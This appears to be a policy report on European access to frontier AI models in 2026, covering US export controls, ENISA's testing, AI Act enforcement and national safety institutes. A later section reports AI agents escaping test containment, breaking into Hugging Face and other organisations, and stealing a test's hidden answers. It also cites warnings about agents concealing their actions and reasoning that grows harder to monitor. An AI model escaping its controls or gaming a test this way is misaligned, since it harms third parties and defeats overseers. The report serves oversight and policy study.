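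Companies can legally refuse. But after the jailbreak, administration officials complained to Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order, and within a day the government used export law against the company. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. After June, companies will probably treat the next voluntary request almost as an instruction.

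Three days after the executive order, the administration issued a memorandum on AI in national security. It tells agencies to make sure no company can switch off an AI system that American forces depend on. Just Security points out that the government then made Anthropic switch off an AI system that US allies depended on.

CAISI does part of the testing. It examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic improved them, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both versions extraordinarily strong. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces export controls, so the commerce secretary can have a model tested and then restrict it.

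In the US, CAISI had no permanent head in November and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report that Euronews summarised in *Washington AI-biztonság felügyeletével foglalkozó kormányzati szerve vezető nélkül maradt* (2026). By contrast, any bank supervisor in Europe could read AISI's results on Mythos Preview in April. If CAISI publishes nothing, foreign governments will learn what it finds only when US officials or the companies choose to tell them.

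### Security and shared knowledge

The security case for limiting who can use a model like Mythos 5 is reasonable. Mayer Brown accepts that the model's reported hacking abilities give a factual basis to fears about foreign military intelligence. Each organisation added to the list also gives intruders another possible route to the model, and a group of unauthorised users had already gained access to Mythos on the day it launched. Hurel, who criticises the order, still sees good arguments for vetting users and controlling the environment they work in.

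Nationality is a poor substitute for that kind of vetting. Under the order, AISI's testers needed the same licence as a Chinese intelligence officer, while an unvetted American needed none. If Anthropic's result with Kimi K2.7 is right, the order also can't have kept this particular exploit from China. Officials may have feared that Amazon's technique would lead to a broader one. That could justify a two-week pause while they checked, but it would be a weak reason for a lasting ban on foreign testers.

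Chatham House also objects that restrictions on valuable technology do not fully stop it from spreading, and that holding back a finished model just before release does not slow the development of the next one. A pause can still give defenders time to patch their systems, though only defenders who have the model benefit fully from the pause.

AISI's work on Fable 5 supports the think tank's main argument, that excluding foreign institutes weakens the evidence about risk. AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, which would have been far more serious than the narrow one Amazon found. Few public bodies anywhere could have got that far. The order then shut AISI out during the weeks when the US government most wanted to know how strong the safeguards were.

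The exclusion probably did little harm to American security in June, because Anthropic, Amazon and CAISI dealt with the flaw themselves in 18 days. A longer exclusion would do more harm, because different teams find different faults and a developer can fix only those it knows about. Giving a few dozen vetted British officials supervised access also carries much less risk than giving 200 companies the model, so there is a strong case for treating evaluators separately from other foreign users.

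Hurel also expects exclusion to push other countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. To limit this shift, Hurel wants governments and companies to publish what triggers a review and how to qualify as a trusted partner. A government could then at least challenge a refusal, which SK Telecom could not do when officials suspected it of links to China. Researchers at the University of Surrey would go further and have governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other.

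## ENISA's five-month wait for Mythos

ENISA began testing a Mythos model in September 2026, five months after Anthropic announced the first one. The June directive was in force for 18 days of that time, so it explains only part of the delay.

### Pressure from Parliament

In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen at the Commission. They warned that the EU's cybersecurity rules were not ready for the new AI hacking tools and asked for ENISA to get access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states were also demanding access, The Next Web reports.

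Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing on 6 May. The company declined, citing short notice, and the committee went ahead without it. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told the committee that talks with Anthropic had not led to access. She also said her office's analysis of Mythos had found "significant capabilities". Without access to the model, that analysis must have relied on what Anthropic and outside testers such as AISI had written about it.

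Others at the hearing played down the problem. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said companies were already fixing their software successfully with less sophisticated models. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, said the discussion was about a class of coming models and that organisations should get basic security right first. AISI had given the same advice in April, but a government can't use it to judge how dangerous the next model will be.

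The Commission could not yet compel access to Mythos. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission would make sure it received access "if needed" once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August.

### OpenAI's offer

Within days of the hearing, OpenAI offered the EU one of its own models that could find and exploit software flaws. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who runs the company's OpenAI for Countries programme, made the offer in a letter to the Commission. The model was GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026). OpenAI planned to share it with the AI Office, governments and businesses under an "EU Cyber Action Plan" that included security briefings from its engineers.

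Schaefer writes that OpenAI had already shared the model, but LaCasse describes talks about access, so it is unclear when any EU body first used it. Regnier said the Commission had held "four or five meetings" with Anthropic by then, and that its discussions with the two companies were "at different stages".

### The offer to ENISA and its terms

Commission officials travelled to San Francisco at the end of May to learn more about Mythos and ask Anthropic to make it available in the EU, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* dates the meeting to 29 May. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, Bloomberg reported on 1 June.

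The two sides still had to agree on the terms. A source told Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, that the priority was a framework for "secure access" on the European side, and an ENISA source said that access was not yet confirmed. The two sides were also negotiating how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, which cites the Financial Times. This was reasonable to negotiate, because an agency that uses Mythos to search its software for flaws has to expose that software to a model running on someone else's servers.

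The June directive interrupted these talks less than two weeks after the offer. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA among the organisations that the order cut off, but ENISA had only been invited and did not yet have access. On 1 July the Commission said the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

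The EU had meanwhile raised the matter with the White House. But the order probably did not cover the older Mythos Preview, so Anthropic could have given ENISA that model in June. There is no report that it did, which suggests that the unsettled terms were also delaying access.

Anthropic did attend a second hearing, on 14 July. The committee had asked for Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, but the company sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* quotes Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member, as telling Politico afterwards that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe". The export controls had ended two weeks earlier, but Greenberg said Anthropic would keep working with the US government on a "sustainable framework" for customers and governments around the world.

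### What ENISA received in September

Regnier confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. He added that the agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026). *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA also had an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

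| Model | Launch in 2026 | Did ENISA have it by 10 September? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | No report that it did |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Yes |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Unclear | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |

Much of the summer's negotiation was about how far ENISA would be allowed to use the model, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). ENISA seems to have received access as a defender. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the agency may use the model only for defence, which was also the general rule for Glasswing's members.

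The Commission's word "testing" does not show whether ENISA's role includes evaluating Mythos 5, because ENISA can test how well the model finds flaws in European software without doing an evaluator's work. Terms that allow only defensive use would presumably rule out some of that work, such as attacks on the model's safeguards.

The Next Web points out that neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos ENISA received. An evaluator might need a configuration with fewer safeguards than Glasswing's members get. It is also unclear what secure system ENISA used. The system mattered because Anthropic had disclosed the day before that Mythos 5 had reached the open internet during a badly configured test.

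ENISA was also a version behind from the start, because Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 nine days before ENISA got access. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, and there are no reports that ENISA has received either version. It is unclear which tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program ENISA has belonged to since October.

#### Was this the AI Act at work?

The AI Act gives the Commission, not ENISA, the power to demand access. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and mentioned no formal demand. The Next Web therefore seems wrong to call ENISA's tests one of the first clear examples of the system that the act was meant to create.

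The law may still have helped indirectly. Anthropic knew the enforcement powers were coming when it made its offer, two months before they began, so it had a reason to settle on terms it could negotiate. The Commission has not said whether the deadline or the pressure from Parliament made any difference.

### Why OpenAI was quicker

ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, whereas Mythos 5 took three months. The gap slightly overstates how much more willing OpenAI was to share its models, because Astra was due to reach paying ChatGPT users within days of its launch, and ENISA may have got the standard version at about the same time as they did. OpenAI's offer of GPT-5.5-Cyber in May is better evidence that it was more willing, since that was a specialised model and Brussels was making no progress with Anthropic at the time.

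OpenAI had an obvious commercial motive, because offering help while a competitor withheld it was good publicity and might win customers later. Osborne, whose job is to deal with governments, told the Commission that OpenAI had begun contacting member states about defending their institutions and utilities. Commercial interest explains OpenAI's eagerness better than Anthropic's reluctance, since Anthropic also sells to Europeans and was being criticised in Parliament for holding back.

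Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic wanted only the best outside testers, to limit leaks and bureaucracy. He called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" compared with AISI. This fits Anthropic's choice of AISI in April. However, OpenAI was offering the AI Office a powerful hacking model in May. AISI had found that GPT-5.5, like Mythos Preview, was well above the earlier trend in hacking ability, so differences in risk probably don't explain why the two companies treated the AI Office differently.

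The US government put more pressure on Anthropic than on OpenAI. In the spring it opposed giving Mythos to more companies, and in June it targeted only Anthropic with its export order. There is no sign that it objected to OpenAI's offer to the EU. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, said in May that if Washington was limiting the EU's access, this would "raise a fundamental issue for Europe's digital sovereignty".

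American pressure best explains the interruption in June, and probably also the absence of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched only for US organisations. The ten weeks between the end of the export controls and ENISA's first tests are harder to explain. Anthropic was still coordinating with Washington over foreign partners and arguing with Brussels over terms. Either could have caused the delay, and the public evidence does not show which mattered more.

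### Can ENISA test a frontier model?

ENISA (2026) describes its work as contributing to EU cyber policy, certifying the security of products and services, and helping member states to cooperate and prepare. It is a sensible choice for defender access because its staff are in regular contact with the national agencies and software makers that would have to act on a flaw Mythos found. But none of the tasks it lists involves measuring what a malicious user could do with an AI model.

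ENISA was also busy before Mythos arrived. Several new EU cybersecurity laws had greatly increased its workload, which led a think tank called interface to ask in a 2025 policy brief whether the agency was "fit for purpose". The Next Web calls testing two frontier models a demanding job for an organisation that is not large. ENISA does not appear to have said how many people are doing the testing.

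By early December 2026, ENISA had apparently published no results from its tests. In its 10 November report on the state of EU cybersecurity, the agency cites frontier AI as a reason to share information faster, but EconoTimes' *EU Cybersecurity Posture Improves, but Threat Level Remains Substantial* (2026), which describes the report, mentions no tests of particular models. ENISA's annual threat report, also published in the autumn, covers events of 2025, so it could not have included the tests.

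ENISA's silence is weak evidence that it has learned nothing, because a defender that finds a flaw in a hospital's software should tell the software maker first and publish later, if at all. But the silence means that ENISA's access has given other governments nothing like the report AISI published in April.

### What the July Action Plan promises

On 7 July, while ENISA was still waiting, the European Commission published its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In it, the Commission admits that most organisations able to test models before release are outside the EU, and complains that access to the best models often depends on "non-transparent, foreign-led processes".

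The plan addresses the shortage of testers with an EU evaluation capacity, which must cover cybersecurity and may also cover areas such as biotechnology. The European Commission expects it to be working in 2027 (*Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Companies could use it as the independent evaluator that the Code of Practice calls for, and the AI Office would then receive the reports. That would make it harder for a company to claim that it could find no qualified evaluator. But the plan offers the capacity as "a European choice" and does not require companies to use it.

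ENISA is building its own testing platform with the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Hospitals, power companies and public authorities will be able to try out AI tools for cyber defence there on simulated networks, without risking damage to real ones. The Commission states that the platform is not for judging whether models comply with the AI Act, because that requires "different skills and resources". Participants must bring their own access to a model and pay their own costs. A power company that Anthropic has turned down could therefore use the platform with another model, but not with Mythos.

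The promise most relevant to ENISA's experience is a European Blueprint for structured access. It will set out which European organisations should get advanced cyber models, how to identify those organisations and what security they need. It should also encourage companies to tell the EU early about planned access programmes. If such terms had existed in June, ENISA and Anthropic might have saved weeks of negotiation. But the Blueprint will be guidance and place no new obligations on companies.

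The Blueprint should also set out what the EU will do if a company or a foreign government withdraws a model. Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, read this as an admission that the Commission expects another cut-off like the one in June. They support the Blueprint but argue that it can only supplement Europe's own AI capabilities. They are right that a contingency plan cannot restore access to a model, but it could specify in advance which other models agencies should use and how to move their work across, which would have helped in June.

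The plan gives ENISA a part in six of its nine key actions, including a campaign to repair open-source software and new guidance on AI-powered attacks, but it announces no extra staff or budget for the agency. The Blueprint and the testing platform are both due by the end of 2026. As of early December, the Commission had apparently not announced that either was finished.

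## The 2026 lab incidents and the EU's first information requests

In July 2026, several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, left a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, and the models broke in to steal the test's hidden answers, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. To judge how serious the incident was, the EU's AI Office had to find out what had happened inside OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco.

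### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI announced the break-in during the week of 20 July and called it "unprecedented". Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue had at first assumed from the attack's sophistication that a leading AI laboratory was behind it. Hugging Face therefore seems to have known about the break-in before it knew who was responsible.

According to later figures from OpenAI, reported in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), more than 700 agents had escaped the company's internal controls and downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face. On 1 October, about ten weeks after its first announcement, OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems. A regulator that relied on the July account would have known of one victim.

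Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, in which Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. This is about one incident per 47,000 runs, though the review may have missed some.

Anthropic said a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left its models connected to the internet when they should have been isolated, so the models did not have to break out. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and told the partner and the affected organisations four days later. The badly configured Mythos 5 test it disclosed in September may be one of the same three incidents.

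According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, apparently because it misidentified them as part of the exercise. With this disclosure, all three leading US developers had admitted to similar failures within two months.

The companies wrote all these accounts themselves. Hugging Face can compare OpenAI's account with its own records, but a smaller organisation may not know that an agent got into its systems until the developer tells it.

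Outsiders could still learn from what the companies published. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, released its first brief on 21 September, about the Hugging Face case. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) first blames neglected basic cybersecurity. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping this incident did not ensure that people could control more capable agents.

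### Who told Brussels, and when

Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, said of the Hugging Face break-in, "We learned of it from a corporate blog." That may be true only of Parliament, because companies can report incidents to the AI Office in confidence. Nobody appears to have published when the office first heard from OpenAI or Anthropic. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that by 3 August the Commission was in talks with both companies about the incidents.

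The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for the first report.

| What the incident led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
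| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The time limit for reporting starts when the company learns that its model was involved. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The break-in at Hugging Face looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. If OpenAI was still assessing the damage in September, it would have had to send the office at least two updates before it announced the 100 notifications. Anthropic may have known by 23 July, when it stopped its evaluations, that a model had broken into somebody's systems. If so, its first report would have been due on 28 July, the day after it told the affected organisations. It is not publicly known whether either company met these deadlines.

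Either company might argue that it had no duty to report. The act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths and the other harms in the table, but it does not specifically mention hacking. The companies could also rely on the act's exemption for testing before release. Press accounts describe the documents that the two companies gave the office as voluntary. That would be consistent with denying a duty to report, but "voluntary" may be the journalists' own word.

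The Commission could not yet impose fines in July, so even a clear breach then would have brought no immediate penalty. A company that still had not reported by 2 August would be in a weaker position.

### The requests of 24 August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, so he had direct experience of how the office deals with them.

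The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer to a simple request, but not for failing to answer. To compel an answer, it has to adopt a formal decision, which the company can challenge in court.

The AI Act does not draw this distinction and allows fines for failing to comply with a request for information, whatever the request is called. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request "is finable on its own". A company might argue that the Commission deliberately borrowed the milder term, but staying silent would be a considerable risk.

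The Commission's Henna Virkkunen described the requests in an interview in early September. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarises what the office wanted to know:

- how developers protect their models and the buildings and machines that house them, including against theft by another AI system
- what access they give outside evaluators, and what they do about the evaluators' safety recommendations
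- how they monitor the use of a model after release

The question about evaluators could be especially useful to a small office, which could learn about a weakness without running a test. A developer chooses its own evaluators under the Code, but it would now have to tell the AI Office if it had ignored their advice.

The Commission did not say who had received the requests. Virkkunen said they did not go to every developer, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral, and none had replied when it published its report. OpenAI and Anthropic had been talking to the Commission since at least the start of August, so they may not have received requests in this round.

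A separate set of requests, about copyright, went to more than 30 AI companies. Mätzler writes that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which suggests that the August letters also went to companies with less powerful models.

Mätzler had found the office very cooperative before August. The requests showed that the office now expected developers to have worked out which category their models belong to, written the documentation, appointed a representative in the EU, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

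### The October requests

Some reports date the first requests later than August. Nemko Digital puts them in the week of 9 September, which seems to be when the news came out. Faisal gives 14 October, but that was the day Virkkunen mentioned the requests in a speech in Dublin. The three subjects in the speech were security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same as in the August requests.

But there was a second round in October. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about "recent loss-of-control incidents", with questions from the act's scientific panel. The panel had held a special meeting on such incidents on 9 October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published on the morning of 14 October, reported that requests had gone to the two companies, probably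 referring to this round. If so, the AI Office sent these requests between 9 and 14 October.

| | August requests | October requests |
|---|---|---|
| Who received them | Developers the Commission has not named | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Main questions | Security, outside evaluators, monitoring, copyright | Every case in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the company has changed since |
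| Known result by early December | None | Both companies have replied, and the Commission is assessing the answers |

The AI Office sent its requests because it judged the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to Euronews, as cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The office was right to ask about every case, since OpenAI's list of possible victims had grown from one to more than 100 after the company's first announcement.

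Under this wording, a company could still claim that a model which was never properly contained did not breach containment. Anthropic's models, for example, reached the internet through a connection that should not have been there. The AI Office would have to define a breach of containment broadly to rule out that claim.

### Does the act cover a test that went wrong?

Virkkunen said on 9 October that the EU's existing rules were perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Many lawyers are less sure, because the AI Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release.

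Faisal reports that Commission officials think the exemption no longer protects a company once an escaped agent has affected people outside the laboratory, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU. Focusing on a test's effects is sensible for a safety law, but the exemption's wording depends on the activity and when it takes place. The exemption also excludes tests in real-world conditions, and the officials might do better to rely on that, though OpenAI could reply that it never meant to run such a test.

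The exemption ends when a company places a model on the market, which gives a simpler argument for some of the models. GPT-5.6 Sol went on general sale on 9 July, so if it escaped after that date, OpenAI was testing a product that Europeans could already buy. The same argument applies to Mythos 5, because the Commission treats it and Fable 5 as one model, and Anthropic had already released Fable 5.

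The argument doesn't work for models that a company never released, such as Anthropic's internal test model and the OpenAI research model that had the broadest confirmed role at Hugging Face. The Commission would have to rely on its argument about effects for these models, or prove that the company used them for more than research. It might therefore win a case about Sol without settling whether the act covers the OpenAI research model.

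*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports another approach, suggested by the people who described the planned cases to Bloomberg. They said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The case would then focus on what the company should have expected when it planned the test, rather than on the break-in. The company could still object that the research was exempt.

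### No proceedings by early December

By 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to do so, possibly in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission has published no findings, and there is no sign that it has used Article 92 to test the models itself.

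The Commission's spokesmen had taken a tougher line than this. On 11 September, Thomas Regnier told reporters it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. But the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU, although its legal case may depend on that.

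Axel Voss, who in 2024 had called for a much larger AI Office, said the enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such fast changes (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). In May, he and four other members of the European Parliament had warned the Commission that the office's resources did not match its tasks.

The pace looks less bad when counted from 2 August, when the powers began. The AI Office took three weeks to send its first requests and about ten weeks to ask OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Four months is not long for a regulator to prepare its first case under a new law. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in that time, so any finding about Sol will concern a model two generations old. For the case to affect newer models, the Commission will also need to examine OpenAI's testing practices.

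### How much the companies still decide

The AI Office can now ask questions that a company cannot safely ignore. This is a real improvement on the spring, when the office depended on what Anthropic chose to tell it about Mythos. Mätzler writes that the office has also opened a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on the models. An engineer who saw a test go wrong could therefore tell the office, even if the company left the incident out of its own report.

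Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, accepts that access is necessary but argues that companies still define the terms on which the office judges them. The Code specifies where a developer must disclose something, but the developer largely decides what is relevant and how much to explain. One of Martino Lena's examples is OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This was cautious, but another developer could count refusals as failures and report a lower level of danger for a similar model.

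OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend) as a safeguard, and said it would not accept any further loss of its ability to monitor that reasoning. Even with this information, a regulator has no agreed standard for deciding whether the release was acceptable. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish its own list of the points at which developers make such judgements, so that it can compare their choices.

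This criticism applies more to the companies' risk assessments than to the October requests. A European organisation may be able to check whether an agent entered its systems, since that is a question of fact. But any fine is likely to depend on whether the AI company had taken enough care beforehand, which is largely a matter of judgement. The AI Office could form its own view by examining the records and the models directly, but so far it has relied on the companies' replies.

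### Trade pressure from Washington

The Commission also has to consider how the US government would respond to a case against OpenAI or Anthropic. President Trump had already threatened tariffs in response to July's Google fine. According to Uuk's summary of New York Times reporting, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners have yet to decide whether to step up AI regulation, given the economic and geopolitical downsides of acting alone.

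There is no direct evidence that the tariff threat has delayed these two cases. The AI Office sent both rounds of requests after Trump made the threat, and Virkkunen has said that the EU will keep enforcing its rules despite American opposition. But a request for information burdens an American company very little. The threat would matter more when the Commission has to decide on a fine.

The EU may find a case about escaped agents easier to defend in Washington than a competition fine. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. These companies would find it awkward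 to call an inquiry into their safety practices protectionist.

A recall would be much riskier for the Commission. It would cut European customers off from a model they were using, as the June directive did, and it might provoke American tariffs. The companies know this, so the threat of a recall is probably less persuasive than the threat of a fine.

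## National institutes in Germany, France, Japan and other countries

The AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models for all 27 EU members, but each member remains responsible for its own national security. The AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's effect on the EU market, so an assessment under the act won't necessarily measure Germany's own exposure. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for Germany to have its own testers. Other governments have set up institutes too, though none of those below appears to have published its own test of a model the developer was withholding from the public.

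### Germany

In April, Germany's BSI could discuss Mythos with Anthropic but could not test the model. On 8 June the National Security Council, which Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs, decided to set up a German AI Safety and Security Institute. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wanted leading experts there to test models such as Mythos quickly, according to dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026). The decision came two years after Germany endorsed the idea of such institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

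Germany's AI safety institute started work in Berlin on 31 August, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). For now it is a "virtual" body that draws on two existing agencies. The BSI handles cybersecurity, and the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of energy and telecoms networks, covers safety more broadly, according to why.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026).

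Nobody outside the government seems to know how many people work at Germany's AI Safety Institute (AISI). The two responsible ministries had not answered a question about its posts and funding by 1 September, when famesystems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026) came out. Eight weeks later, the government still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026).

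Outsiders have suggested budgets of €60 million to €75 million a year for a German institute, close to the £66 million that AISI receives annually according to Pralle and colleagues. But German rules normally stop federally funded bodies from paying staff more than comparable federal employees, so a large budget alone would not attract experts whom AI companies also want. One payroll company found that pay for AI safety specialists had risen 45 per cent since 2023.

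Pralle and colleagues therefore favour a state-owned company modelled on SPRIND, the federal agency that funds high-risk inventions. A 2023 law lets SPRIND decide for itself when it has compelling reasons to pay more, and carry 30 per cent of its annual federal funding into later years. These freedoms come from that law, so the institute would gain little from becoming a company unless parliament passed a similar one.

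#### What the institute should test

Germans also disagree about what the institute should work on. Bitkom (2026), the digital industry association, wants it to measure what frontier models can do, try to misuse them and report regularly to the chancellery and the ministries. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence would add privacy, ethics and the use of AI in hiring, healthcare and policing. An institute without a settled budget can hardly do all of this. Data protection and employment authorities already handle much of what the researchers would add, but no German authority has shown that it can test a frontier model.

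Pralle and colleagues suggest including specialised models that could be as dangerous as general-purpose ones, such as models trained on genomes that might help someone design a pathogen. This extension does seem worth the effort, because the AI Act's rules on systemic risk cover only general-purpose models, so the AI Office may never examine specialised ones.

#### A research body inside two regulators

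The German institute has no power to compel a company. The government describes it as a non-regulatory body, partly so that developers will trust it with unreleased models. But both of its parent agencies enforce laws. In July Bundesnetzagentur (2026) set out its new role as the central coordinator of AI Act supervision in Germany. Developers might worry that the agency would use confidential test data to ask the European Commission to act against them.

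Pralle and colleagues would limit what the institute tells the two agencies to general findings that don't identify a developer. That would reassure companies, but it would also make the findings less likely to lead to action. Wählisch points out that Germany has not decided which authority must act when the institute finds a serious threat, and warns that it could produce impressive research that changes nothing. The government could agree with developers in advance on a short list of findings that the institute must always pass on, such as a working attack on a power grid, so that companies would know what they were risking.

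BSI president Claudia Plattner has called the AI industry's voluntary commitments insufficient, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *BSI wirft KI-Anbietern laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit vor* (2026). Her criticism is fair after the summer's break-ins, but the BSI will depend on the same companies' goodwill for access.

### France and Spain

France started earlier, launching INESIA, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, in early 2025. INESIA has no legal identity of its own and brings together four existing organisations that work on cybersecurity, digital research, technical testing and regulation. This structure let France start without passing a new law or hiring new staff, but it also makes INESIA's size hard to judge. The institute does not appear to have published its budget or how many technical staff it has.

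INESIA has taken part in the international tests described below, but there is no sign that it has had access to a Mythos model. In the National Assembly, Lemoine asked the economy minister what guarantees France had (*Mythos, l'ENISA et la souveraineté numérique*).

Some in France would not want the access. Arthur Mensch, CEO of the French AI company Mistral, told a parliamentary inquiry that Mythos should not scan the army's code because the army would come to depend on it almost irreversibly. According to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*, Mensch also claimed that Mistral's models could find the same flaws.

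Mensch has an obvious commercial interest, and the second claim is doubtful. Grimm's *Getting frontier access* puts Mistral's Medium 3.5 behind GPT-5.4 nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model. The worry about dependence is stronger, since the June directive showed how suddenly a foreign model can become unavailable, but it mainly concerns defender access. If INESIA tested Mythos on a simulated network, it would not have to show Anthropic any military code, and losing the model afterwards would not deprive the army of a tool it relied on.

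Spain's AESIA monitors the safe deployment of AI, according to The Decoder. This supervisory role concerns products in use more than the abilities of unreleased models. AESIA's technical staff and budget are unclear, as is whether it has tested any frontier model.

### Japan

Japan got access to Mythos before the EU. On 12 May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, that the Japanese government and companies would receive access within two weeks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026). The next day, Reuters' *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026) cited a source who gave the same timetable for the country's three largest banks.

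Japan waited three weeks for access to Mythos. On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, and Katayama said the Japanese government and several financial institutions were among them (Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026)). Two weeks later, no European bank had the model. Japan probably kept its access during the June directive, because it had received the older Mythos Preview.

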